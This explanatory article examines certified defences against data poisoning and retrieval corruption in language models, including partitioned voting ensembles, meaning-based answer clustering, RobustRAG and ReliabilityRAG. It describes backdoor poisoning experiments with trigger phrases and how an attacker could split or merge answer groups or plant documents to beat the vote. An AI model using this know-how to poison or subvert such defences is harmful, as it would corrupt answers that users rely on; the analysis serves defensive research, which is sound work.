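# Voting over free-text answers grouped by meaning: can a data poisoner split or merge the groups?

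## How models trained on separate data vote, and why free text needs grouping

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters a machine-learning model's training examples to change what the finished model does. One family of defences trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on every answer, so a poisoner who can tamper with only a few examples affects only a few voters. This defence has a mathematical guarantee when the answers come from a fixed list, such as the ten digits that a picture might show. But language models answer in free text, and two models that agree rarely use the same words, so a system has to group the answers by meaning before it can count them. The proof behind the guarantee does not cover this grouping step, which takes the poisoner's text as input along with the rest.

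### The partition defence

Developers gather much of a language model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attack needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents, each made up of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, so a large volume of clean data alone gives little protection.

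The partition defence limits how many models each poisoned example can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed the version that later work builds on, for image classifiers. A hash function (a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a number) assigns each training example to one of many disjoint parts. Each part is used to train one member of the voting ensemble. Every member answers each question, and the system returns the answer with the most votes, even without a majority.

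The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the parts followed the order of the examples in a file, one deletion near the top would shift everything below it and could change every part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed. An untouched part then always yields exactly the same member. Under these conditions, inserting or deleting an example changes one part and at most one member. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may hash to a different part. A poisoner with a budget of *k* insertions and deletions can therefore affect at most *k* members.

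### How large a margin is safe

The proof grants the poisoner more than a real one is likely to have: a single changed example in a part gives full control of that member's vote. Suppose that without poisoning answer A has *a* votes and some other answer B has *b*. The worst the poisoner can do is to take *k* members that voted for A and make them vote for B. Each such member lowers A's count by one and raises B's by one, so the gap shrinks by two. A still wins outright if

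*a* − *k* > *b* + *k*, that is, if *a* − *b* > 2*k*.

Votes are whole numbers, so the condition requires a margin (the leader's votes minus the runner-up's) of at least 2*k* + 1. An answer that meets it has a certificate, a proof that no poisoning within the budget can change the result. For example, if 25 members split 15, 8 and 2 over three answers, the margin is 7, which equals 2 × 3 + 1, so the vote withstands three captured members but not four.

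| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Three members move from A to B | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Four members move from A to B | 11 | 12 | 2 |

Levine and Feizi strengthen this result slightly by breaking ties according to a fixed order of the answers. A margin of 2*k* is then enough when the leading answer comes earlier in that order. Free text has no obvious such order, and Ghitu and Wicker (2026) require a margin of 2*k* + 1 when they extend the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

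The assumption that one example captures a member is probably very pessimistic. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to compromise a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If anything like their threshold holds for the members of an ensemble, a poisoner would need scores of documents in each of many parts. The threshold may well be lower for members, though, because they train on far less data and often only fine-tune an existing model. Ghitu and Wicker also tested an attack by poisoning 10% of a dataset of human preferences and training an ensemble of 20 members on it. That much poison will have reached every part, so the certificate, which is only a lower bound on the protection, guarantees nothing here. Even so, in the case where the attack worked best, its success rate fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against the ensemble.

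More members make larger margins possible, but each member learns from less data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi found that with 1,200 members the typical member got 77% of test images right and the vote got 95.9% right. At least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 448 insertions or deletions. With 3,000 members, the number of certified changes rose to 509, although the typical member was right less than half the time. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, going from 50 members to 250 reduced both the accuracy of the vote, from 70% to 56%, and the certified budget, from 9 changes to 5.

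On MNIST, members that are wrong half the time can still produce a vote that is right 93% of the time, because the wrong votes are spread over nine digits while the right ones all go to the same digit. The right votes add up only because each digit has exactly one label.

This scheme works well for language models when the list of possible answers is short. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to pick the right software tool for a request out of 150. For the median test request, a poisoner would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to cause a different valid tool call, close to the maximum of about 250 for 500 voters. However, the certificate guarantees only that an answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct, and the ensemble chose the right tool only 67% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning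 data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in the original web text would have reached all of them.

### Why the count fails for free text

A system asks twelve members, "Who was queen when the Spanish Armada sailed?" Ten are honest and answer correctly, but each uses a different wording, such as "Elizabeth I", "Queen Elizabeth I", "It was Elizabeth the First" or "Elizabeth Tudor". A poisoner controls the other two, which both reply "Mary I". If the system counts identical strings, each correct wording gets one vote and "Mary I" wins with two, even though ten members agree on the correct answer.

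The same difficulty arises in any majority vote over free text, including the common case where one model answers a question many times. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, contrast an arithmetic problem, where the likely lines of reasoning all end in "24", with the question of what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common. One answer is that they all served as presidents of the United States, and another is that each of them occupied the White House as U.S. president. These answers have the same meaning but no shared string to count. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) describes majority voting as usable only where a program can easily extract the answers and put them into a standard form. To vote anyway on HotpotQA, a set of questions with free-form answers, the researchers looked for stretches of text shared by several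 responses and counted how many responses contained each one. Ghitu and Wicker, who also use exact matching, let members vote on short phrases because votes over whole responses are split among too many different responses.

The alternative is to count votes by meaning instead of by exact match. A clusterer does this with a pairwise test and a grouping rule. The test decides whether two answers mean the same thing, and the rule forms groups from those decisions. Each group then receives the votes of all the answers in it.

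### Two tests for sameness of meaning

One of the two usual tests relies on entailment. A text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically infer that the second is true. "She lives in Paris" entails "She lives in France", but the reverse does not hold. Two texts that entail each other have the same meaning, at least for practical purposes. The two-way entailment test checks for this with an entailment model, usually a fairly small language model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The test runs the model once in each direction and accepts the pair only if both labels are entailment.

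The test became popular through *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which used it for a different problem, detecting when a language model is unsure of its answer. Measuring how widely a model's sampled answers spread overstates its uncertainty if "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. If those two wordings have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their shared meaning has a probability of 0.9. The paper therefore groups the samples by two-way entailment and computes the spread over groups, which it calls semantic entropy. It places the question in front of each answer before the comparison, because "Paris" alone makes no claim and so cannot entail anything. In a check against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two question sets, the test agreed with the human labels 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other.

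The other test uses an encoder model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. If each embedding is treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how close they are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. Two answers match if the cosine reaches a chosen threshold, which Luo and colleagues set at 0.8.

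Both tests are in current use. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from few samples, adopts the two-way entailment procedure with a newer entailment model. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) groups answers by cosine similarity and names two-way entailment as a possible substitute. One reason to prefer embeddings is that they need less computation. An encoder processes each answer once, and comparing the embeddings takes only simple arithmetic. If every pair is compared, two-way entailment over 25 answers takes 600 runs of the entailment model, two for each of the 300 pairs, and over 500 answers it takes almost 250,000. But *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that embeddings measure similarity, which is only a proxy for sameness. A sentence and its negation may have similar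 embeddings because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

Neither test is always better. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, used both to detect false answers to questions about medical images. Embeddings often did better when applied directly to the generated answers, while entailment did better on longer, sentence-length responses and with one of the three models they tried. They measured how well the groups helped to detect errors by an honest model. Nobody in this line of work tried to deceive the clusterer, and Kuhn and colleagues state that their method offers no protection against a model capable of deception.

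### When matches do not form clean groups

"Means the same as" should be an equivalence relation for the vote count to be well defined. In such a relation, every answer matches itself; if A matches B, then B matches A; and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C (transitivity). It divides any collection of answers into non-overlapping groups in exactly one way, so each meaning has a definite number of votes.

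Ideally, sameness of meaning is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The tests that approximate it satisfy the first two properties without much trouble, since two-way entailment checks both directions and the angle between two vectors is the same in either order, but they fail transitivity. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their test sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so it is not strictly transitive and the groups may depend on the order of the comparisons, though they found no noticeable problem in practice. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, attribute the same defect to both ambiguity in language and errors by the entailment model.

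With embeddings, this failure can happen without any error. Suppose the arrow for B lies between those for A and C, at 30 degrees from each. The cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.87, which is above a threshold of 0.8, so B matches both. The angle between A and C is 60 degrees, and its cosine is 0.5, so they do not match. Cases like this can occur at any threshold short of a perfect match.

Suppose one member answers the Armada question with "Elizabeth I", who was queen when the Armada sailed in 1588, and another answers "Elizabeth II", who came to the throne in 1952. A competent test should not match these two answers. But if a third member answers "Queen Elizabeth", a test may match that answer with both of them. "Queen Elizabeth" is then a bridge answer, one that matches two answers that do not match each other.

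The pair of names comes from Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, who used a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. They treat "queen elizabeth ii" as entailing the vaguer "queen elizabeth" but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test would keep the two apart. A bridge therefore needs a looser test. Placing the Armada question before the answers can supply some of that looseness, because a reader would then reasonably take "Queen Elizabeth" to mean Elizabeth I, which makes that match defensible. Matching it with "Elizabeth II" would be a mistake, but a plausible one for a small entailment model or an encoder given three nearly identical strings.

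Suppose 12 members answer "Elizabeth I", 10 answer "Elizabeth II" and 3 answer "Queen Elizabeth". If the three vague answers join the first group, the correct answer wins 15 to 10. If they join the second, it loses 12 to 13. If the clusterer treats every chain of matches as one group, all 25 answers fall into that group and the vote can't choose between the two queens. The pairwise verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on the rule that turns them into groups and, with some rules, on which answer comes first.

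### What the poisoner can do

From here on, the poisoner fully controls the answers of up to *k* members and can choose any text for each member and each question. The limit of *k* applies to each question separately, as in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The poisoner does not alter the honest members' answers, which come from models trained on untouched data, or tamper with the entailment model or the encoder.

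We leave open whether the poisoner can predict the honest answers, because this matters a lot to some attacks and varies between systems. Certificates usually rest on worst-case assumptions. Ghitu and Wicker suppose an attacker who knows the dataset, the model architecture, the settings and the order of training. Such an attacker could in principle train the honest members independently and see how they will answer, provided they do not choose their words at random. A more typical attacker has to guess, and may guess well for a short factual question but will hardly ever match the wording of a paragraph of advice.

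The derivation of 2*k* + 1 assumed that a captured member changes only its own vote. When a clusterer groups the answers before the votes are counted, the honest members' texts stay the same, but how they are grouped may depend on what the captured members write. The poisoner could then conceivably do two kinds of damage.

A split happens when answers with the same meaning end up in different groups. In the earlier vote of 15 to 8 to 2, the margin of 7 should withstand three captured members. But if the poisoner captures just one of the fifteen, fourteen honest votes remain for the leading answer. If the poisoned text somehow caused the clusterer to divide those into two groups of seven, the runner-up would win with eight.

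A merge puts answers with different meanings in one group. "Queen Elizabeth" might combine the votes for both queens, or a malicious answer might enter the honest group and share in its votes. The harm then depends on the group's representative, which is the text the system returns for that group. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* uses the most frequent wording in the group, which favours honest answers if they share the same wording. Luo and colleagues return the group's earliest answer, so a malicious answer that came first and matched the honest ones would win with their votes and reach the user.

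## First view: count only exact words and phrases

A voting system can rule out the poisoner's splits and merges by counting two answers together only if they are the same string. Honest members then lose votes when they word the same answer differently. Ghitu and Wicker apply this approach to language models. RobustRAG, an earlier defence against corrupted documents, applies it to single words.

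### What exact matching guarantees

String identity is transitive, so no answer can bridge two groups. Whether two strings are identical also depends only on those two strings, so every honest vote stays in its group whatever text a captured member produces. The poisoner can join the honest group only by submitting the honest answer, which the system then returns. The proof for image classifiers therefore also holds with strings in place of digits, and a margin of 2*k* + 1 is safe.

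Exact matching doesn't need a trusted model either. An entailment model or an encoder is itself trained on data, and it makes errors that a poisoner can look for. A poisoner cannot make an exact comparison treat two different strings as identical.

Developers who train reasoning models face a similar choice. They reward a model when its final answer matches a known correct one, and they can check the match with hand-written rules or a language model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the two on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules recognised only 86% of correct answers on average and 78% on a harder set of questions. Language-model judges accepted many of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. However, judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool with empty characters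 or garbled text, while judges that give a verdict directly, as entailment models do, were much harder to fool.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) found much the same trade-off in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. In one audit, four configurations of common rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the correct answer. But some language-model judges approved a response that was just a single colon. A vote has no known correct answer to compare against, but the corresponding errors are splitting a group by rejecting an equivalent answer and merging two groups by accepting a different one.

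Matching rules are this safe only if they stay close to identity. Gupta and Joshi also report a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. With such a tolerance, 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 does not match 10,002, so matching is no longer transitive. Putting every answer into lower case before the count keeps matching transitive, because the system converts each answer independently and then tests for identity.

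### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties that a certificate can cover. An output is stable if no poisoning within the budget can change it, and valid if no such poisoning can turn it into a harmful output that the defender named in advance. The harmful output may be a class, a phrase or a single token (the word or piece of a word that a language model generates at each step).

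Validity usually withstands more poisoning than stability does. The earlier vote of 15 to 8 to 2 is stable against only three captured members. But if only C is harmful, the poisoner has to move seven votes from A to C, which leaves 8, 8 and 9, so validity holds against six. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm finds this number by working through the most efficient attack. It takes votes from the leader until the leader is level with the runner-up, then from both until they are level with the third answer, and so on. It gives each vote to the harmful answer and stops when that answer leads.

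The distinction matters for free text because most changes of wording are harmless. A poisoner who changes "Elizabeth I" to "Queen Elizabeth I" breaks stability, but the answer still names the same person.

The calculation requires naming the harmful output, but it uses only the number of votes for each string. All strings that no honest member would write therefore have the same protection, and the poisoner gains nothing by rephrasing a harmful message as another such string. A harm with no particular string to name, such as a missing safety warning, is harder to handle. Any reply without the warning serves the poisoner, including one that some honest members already give.

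### Voting on phrases

An ensemble can write a reply by voting on one token at a time, with every member continuing from the winning token, but the members then have to wait for each other at every step. Phrase-level voting reduces the waiting. Each member writes the next *m* tokens on its own, and the system counts identical phrases and adds the most common one to the reply. For the certificate, each possible sequence of *m* tokens is a label, like a digit. A reply of several phrases is only as stable as its least stable phrase, because a change to any phrase changes the reply.

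Voting on short phrases lets members that chose a different wording rejoin the others early. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens, because votes on whole replies scatter and may leave the winner with only a small lead.

A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose an ensemble has 500 honest members. At each token, 95% of those still following the leading wording stay with it, and each member that leaves writes something different. After *m* tokens, 500 × 0.95^*m* members share the leading phrase. To install a new phrase, a poisoner does best to capture members of that group, and needs just over half of them.

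| Phrase length in tokens | Members sharing the leading phrase | Captured members needed to install a new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 238 |
| 5 | 387 | 194 |
| 20 | 179 | 90 |
| 50 | 38 | 20 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 |

At 100 tokens, two captured members who produce the same malicious text beat 498 honest members, even if all 498 give the same advice.

Honest answers may instead gather around a few popular wordings, and this also costs a lot of protection. Suppose *n* members agree in meaning but divide evenly over *s* wordings. Once the poisoner has captured *k* of them, the other *n* − *k* still share *s* wordings, so the most common one has at least (*n* − *k*)/*s* votes. To win, the poisoner needs

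*k* > (*n* − *k*)/*s*, that is, *k* > *n*/(*s* + 1).

If 500 members all use one wording, a poisoner needs to capture 251 of them to choose the system's answer, but only 51 if they are split evenly among nine wordings. With nine wordings there is also no stability, because the most popular ones are tied and a single captured member can decide which of them the system returns.

### Tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker's best result, for the ensemble that picks software tools, comes from a task where votes hardly scatter. The certificate there covers validity, with every other valid tool call counted as harmful. Exact matching is right here because software accepts a tool's name only in its exact form. If a member gets the name slightly wrong, its call would fail, so nothing is lost by ignoring its vote.

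The main drawback is computing time. Running the 500 members one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although enough processors working in parallel would remove the delay. Ghitu and Wicker also tried training only the last three of each member's sixteen layers. This made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median budget from 249 to 163. Without fine-tuning, the original model chose the right tool 40% of the time.

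The experiment scored only the choice of tool. A complete call also has arguments, and some of these, such as a search query or the body of an email, are free text. If a system voted on whole calls, the votes would again scatter across different wordings.

### Prose

For conversational replies, Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between pairs of replies into 20 parts and trained one voting member on each part. They did this with three models of one to four billion parameters. With a budget of one poisoned example, plain voting certified about the first six tokens of a reply on average. With a budget of nine, the average fell to half a token or less, and only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model, had a certified first token. When nine of the 20 members can be captured, a token can be certified only if there is almost no disagreement in the vote.

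A run-off improves these numbers without comparing meanings. After the first vote, every member chooses between the two leading tokens, so a member whose first choice was unpopular can still affect the result. With a budget of five, this raised the share of prompts with a stable first token from 45–70% to 91–96%. With a budget of one, it lengthened the stable opening to about eight tokens, which is still only part of a sentence.

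Validity lasted longer. Ghitu and Wicker supplied the beginning of a known harmful reply and calculated whether the poisoner could force the next token, which is a hard test for the defence. On average, they could rule out the harmful continuation for 20 to 25 tokens when the poisoner had a budget of one, and for 8 or 9 tokens when the budget was nine. They also certified 100 prompts together under one shared budget. The members worth capturing differ from prompt to prompt, so a poisoner who wants to corrupt many replies cannot choose the best members for each one, and the certified length stayed above 21 tokens even with a budget of nine. That guarantee covers only the average over the prompts, so it is little help against a poisoner who cares about a single question.

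When members voted on phrases of five tokens, later phrases were more robust than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that many of the replies had settled into stock refusals, an effect they expect to grow as each member gets less data. Refusals, like tool names, suit exact matching because there are few ways to write them. A detailed, helpful reply has no standard wording, so the gain in robustness probably does not extend to it.

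The ensemble looks better in Ghitu and Wicker's attack experiment than in the certificates. The poison was meant to make a model bring up immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured how much more often the chosen name appeared than in a clean model's replies. The ensemble, which voted token by token, lowered this figure in all 24 combinations of model, name and randomness setting, even where it was only 1.3% for the single model.

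Voting plausibly explains much of the improvement, because a name enters the reply only if it gets more votes than any other token at the same position. But each member also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so some of the improvement may come from members having learned less of everything, including the attack.

### Counting keywords

Long answers that never match in full may still share words. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built RobustRAG on this observation in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The attacker plants a malicious document among the search results. Unlike poisoned training data, this attack leaves the model itself sound, and the attacker's text arrives only with the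 question. The aggregation problem is the same in both cases, since the system has to combine several texts and an attacker controls a few of them.

RobustRAG asks the model to answer the question separately from each document. A corrupted document can then affect only one answer, much as a poisoned example affects only one member in the partition defence. The system discards replies of "I don't know" and extracts keywords from the rest, counting each keyword at most once per answer so that repeating it doesn't add votes. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, sorts them alphabetically and asks the model to answer the question again using those keywords instead of the documents. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings, but both add a vote for "Everest".

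Keyword counting was used earlier to protect private data. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) counted words across answers generated from separate sets of private examples, then prompted the model with the most frequent words. The method added randomness to the counts to limit what the output could reveal about any one example.

For short questions, RobustRAG keeps a keyword if it appears in at least 0.2*n* answers or in three, whichever is lower, where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". One corrupted document can therefore introduce a keyword of its own when there are five such answers, because the threshold is one, but not when there are ten, because the threshold is two.

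The certificate sorts the honest keywords by their counts. An attacker who can only add documents cannot remove a word that already reaches the threshold, or raise a word to the threshold if it is too far below. The attacker controls only the words in between. Xiang and colleagues generate a final answer for every possible selection of those words and take the worst one as the guaranteed result. Fifteen such words allow 32,768 selections, and Xiang and colleagues treat any question with more than fifteen as uncertified.

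Keyword aggregation was tested on samples of 100 questions, with ten documents per question, one of which the attacker controlled. With the model Mistral-7B and no attack, it correctly answered 71% of the questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Keyword aggregation was certified to stay correct under any such attack on 38% of the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answered 61% correctly without an attack and was certified on 26%. When the RealtimeQA questions were multiple choice and the system could take a plain majority vote, the certified share was 71%, so much of the guarantee is lost in moving from fixed options to free text.

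Those certificates assume that the attacker adds a document that displaces the lowest-ranked one. Capturing an ensemble member also removes an honest vote, so an attacker who can alter any of the original documents is a closer comparison. Against that attacker, the certified share fell to 28% on RealtimeQA and 20% on Natural Questions.

### What keywords leave out

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that extracting keywords can lose valuable information from longer answers. When the task was to write a short biography, keyword aggregation with Mistral-7B scored 64.8 out of 100 without an attack, against 78.4 for the undefended system. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, made this loss of information their main criticism. In their tests with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, keyword aggregation scored 56 on biographies and the undefended system 72.6. But when they planted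 malicious instructions in the lowest-ranked document, the keyword score fell only to 51.9, while the undefended score fell to 18.5. On RealtimeQA, where answers are short, keyword aggregation was no less accurate than the undefended system, with 65% correct against 64%.

The extractor for short answers keeps nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs but drops verbs. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "The drug lowers blood pressure" therefore produce the same keywords, so an honest answer and its opposite add to the same counts. The system merges them even though it compares only exact words. Which claim appears in the final answer then depends on how the model interprets "drug" and "blood pressure".

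This reliance on a final model would matter more in a voting ensemble. In RobustRAG, the model can be trusted because the attacker has access only to the documents. If the training data is poisoned, a model trained on all of it could turn harmless keywords into a malicious answer. The defender would need a separate clean model to write the reply, so exact matching would then depend on a trusted model.

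Shen and colleagues avoid the loss of information by keeping whole documents. They use an entailment model to find which separate answers contradict each other, then give the answering model the largest set of documents whose answers are compatible. Their method scored 73 on the biographies, about the same as the undefended system, but its guarantee depends on how often the entailment model is wrong.

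## Second view: compare answers by meaning and assume few comparison errors

ReliabilityRAG compares whole answers with an entailment model, which will sometimes be wrong. Shen and colleagues prove that if these errors are rare enough and the attacker controls few enough documents, the system will almost always discard everything the attacker wrote. They designed the method for retrieved documents, but it could also filter the answers of a voting ensemble.

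### The largest set without contradictions

Like RobustRAG, the system gets a separate answer from each document and drops any "I don't know". An entailment model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers is contradictory. If the estimate reaches 0.5, the system counts the pair as a contradiction. The exact threshold matters little, because most estimates are close to 0 or 1.

The verdicts form a contradiction graph. Each document is a point, and a line joins two points if their answers contradict each other. The system searches for the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. It gives the documents in that set to the language model and returns the model's new answer.

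If several sets tie for largest, the system prefers higher-ranked documents. Search engine developers have spent more than twenty years making it hard to push a page to the top, so an attacker can more easily plant a document near the bottom. A voting ensemble has no such ranking. Its members are equally trustworthy, and a poisoner who knows the hash function can target a chosen member by rewording an example until it lands in that member's part of the data.

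In slides about the method, Shen and colleagues use a question about the best-selling smartphone in the United States in 2023. Five documents, in order of rank, give these answers:

| Document | Origin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | iPhone 14 |
| 2 | Honest | iPhone 14 |
| 3 | Honest | iPhone |
| 4 | Planted | fakePhone |
| 5 | Planted | fakePhone |

An entailment model that makes no mistakes finds six contradictions, one for each pair of an honest and a planted document. The largest set without a contradiction is {1, 2, 3}, so the planted documents are excluded. A strict two-way entailment test would do worse. "iPhone 14" entails "iPhone", but "iPhone" does not entail "iPhone 14", so the third answer would be grouped alone and "iPhone 14" would tie with "fakePhone" at two votes each.

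If the model misses the contradictions between document 5 and documents 1 and 2, the set {1, 2, 5} is as large as {1, 2, 3}, and the system chooses {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5. If the model also misses the contradiction between documents 3 and 5, the largest set is {1, 2, 3, 5}, which includes a planted document.

The rule also handles bridge answers well. In the earlier vote of 12 for "Elizabeth I", 10 for "Elizabeth II" and 3 for "Queen Elizabeth", "Queen Elizabeth" is compatible with both of the other answers. But every pair in the chosen set has to be compatible, so it can join either group without merging them. The correct answer, "Elizabeth I", therefore wins by 15 to 13.

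### How many errors the guarantee allows

If the entailment model never errs and the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents, the largest set consists of exactly the honest documents. The honest answers don't contradict each other, so they form a set containing more than half of the documents. Any set with a malicious answer excludes every honest one, so it contains fewer than half.

The main theorem allows for two kinds of error. A false alarm is a contradiction reported between two honest answers, and a miss is a contradiction not reported between an honest answer and a malicious one. Let *n* be the number of answers, *k* the number that the attacker controls and *h* = *n* − *k* the number of honest ones. The theorem applies if *k* is at most *n*/5 and if, for some μ between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1,

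false-alarm rate < μ / *h*, and

miss rate < ((1 − μ)*h* − 1) / ((1 + δ)*e* *h*), where *e* ≈ 2.718.

Under these conditions, the probability that the largest set contains any malicious answer falls exponentially with *n* once *n* is large enough. The theorem assumes nothing about how the entailment model compares two malicious answers.

μ is the share of honest answers that the system can tolerate losing to false alarms. A larger μ permits more false alarms but fewer misses. δ is a safety factor. A δ close to zero permits the most misses, but the failure probability then falls slowly.

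With 20 answers, 4 of them malicious, μ = 0.25 and a very small δ, the entailment model may wrongly flag just under 1.6% of honest pairs as contradictions and miss about 25% of the contradictions between honest and malicious answers. The proof shows why the two limits differ so much. Removing one answer from each wrongly flagged pair leaves a set without contradictions, so four false alarms remove at most four of the sixteen honest answers and leave at least twelve. A largest set with a single malicious answer must therefore include at least eleven honest ones, and the model would have to miss all eleven contradictions. If it misses each one independently with probability 0.25, the probability of missing all eleven is about one in four million. Summed over all possible choices of malicious and honest answers, the probability is still under half a percent.

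With 20 answers, most of the remaining risk comes from false alarms. The general inequality in the proof shows only that the chance of more than four false alarms is at most 54%, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. But the inequality is loose, and a direct calculation puts the chance at about 4%.

Shen and colleagues also simulated small collections, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and miss rates of 20% and 40%. Malicious documents almost never entered a largest set until the attacker controlled more than about 3 of 10 documents or 7 of 20. The method therefore seems to tolerate more errors than the theorem allows, as long as the errors are independent, as the simulation also assumed.

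### Larger ensembles need a more accurate model

The limit on false alarms tightens as the number of answers grows. The table assumes that one fifth of the answers are malicious, with μ = 0.25 and a very small δ.

| Answers | Honest answers | Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3.1% | 23% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 500 | 400 | 0.06% | 27% |

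Sixteen honest answers form 120 pairs, but 400 form 79,800, and each pair is another chance of a false alarm.

This is a weakness of the method as well as a limit of the proof. Suppose 400 honest members each word the same answer differently, 100 captured members all submit one malicious answer, and the entailment model raises false alarms on 5% of honest pairs, as in the simulation. If the errors are independent, there is almost no chance that even 100 of the honest answers have no false alarm among them. The captured members' identical answers form a set of 100, so the largest such set has to include malicious answers, even though 80% of the members are honest and agree.

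Another obstacle is that the search checks every possible subset of answers, about a million for 20 answers but more than 10^15 for 50. For larger collections, Shen and colleagues repeatedly draw two documents at random, favouring higher-ranked ones, and have the language model answer from each pair. They then apply the contradiction graph to these answers, using 20 in their experiments. If malicious documents carry 10% of the total weight, 81% of the pairs should be free of them, and they calculate a success probability of at least 97.86%.

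That figure allows up to half of the 20 answers to come from contaminated pairs, which is safe only if the entailment model makes no errors. The theorem for imperfect models allows only a fifth. Since 19% of the pairs contain a malicious document on average, the same formula would require about 15,000 draws to keep the contaminated fraction below a fifth with 95% confidence, and an exact search over that many answers is impossible.

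### Accuracy on standard tests

Shen and colleagues chose an entailment model that labels about 91% of pairs correctly on MNLI, a standard test set, and 70.2% on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult pairs. At face value, the error rate of about 9% on MNLI is almost six times the 1.6% limit on false alarms for 20 answers, and the 29.8% error rate on ANLI is slightly above the limit on misses.

However, these accuracies don't directly measure the false-alarm rate or the miss rate. The tests have three labels, and confusing entailment with neutrality lowers a model's accuracy without changing the contradiction graph. A false alarm also involves two honest answers to the same question, which may differ by only a word or two, whereas MNLI contains many kinds of sentence pairs. The false-alarm rate could be far below 9% for short answers, but higher for long ones, since entailment models usually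 train on pairs of single sentences. The miss rate depends on what the attacker writes, and an attacker can look for text that the model handles badly.

The choice of entailment model made little difference in the experiments. With a model trained only on MNLI, the system answered 68% of RealtimeQA questions correctly when the attacker controlled the top document of ten and 62% when the attacker controlled the last. With the original model, it answered 68% and 60% correctly.

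### Errors that come together

Shen and colleagues assume in their proof that errors on different pairs are independent, although the theorem does not state this assumption. The figure of one in four million depends on it, because the calculation multiplies eleven probabilities.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an entailment model normally returns the same result every time it compares the same two strings. If all sixteen honest answers are "Elizabeth I", a malicious answer goes through the same comparison sixteen times, so with a miss rate of 25% it has a 25% chance of passing all sixteen. If all four captured members submit an answer that passes, all four get through. Small differences in wording among the honest answers probably don't help much, because a text that the model fails to recognise as contradicting "Elizabeth I" will often get past "Queen Elizabeth I" too.

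False alarms also come in groups. If sixteen honest answers are evenly divided between two wordings, and the entailment model wrongly labels those wordings as contradictory, that single mistake produces 64 false alarms. It also splits the vote, reducing the largest honest set from sixteen answers to eight. That set still outnumbers four malicious answers, but not if the model also rejects several other honest wordings.

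Shen and colleagues tested how well the system tolerates errors by reversing each contradiction verdict with a fixed probability, which again made the errors independent of each other. When the attacker controlled one of ten documents, accuracy on RealtimeQA stayed at 65% to 67% with 10% of verdicts reversed and fell to 51% to 55% with 50% reversed.

The result at 50% casts doubt on how much of the protection comes from comparing meanings. When half of the verdicts are reversed at random, the graph contains no information about the answers, yet the system still got 51% of questions right when the attacker controlled the lowest-ranked document, compared with 12% without a defence. That improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as discarding some of the documents and favouring higher ranks when sets tie. An ensemble without a ranking would lose some of this benefit.

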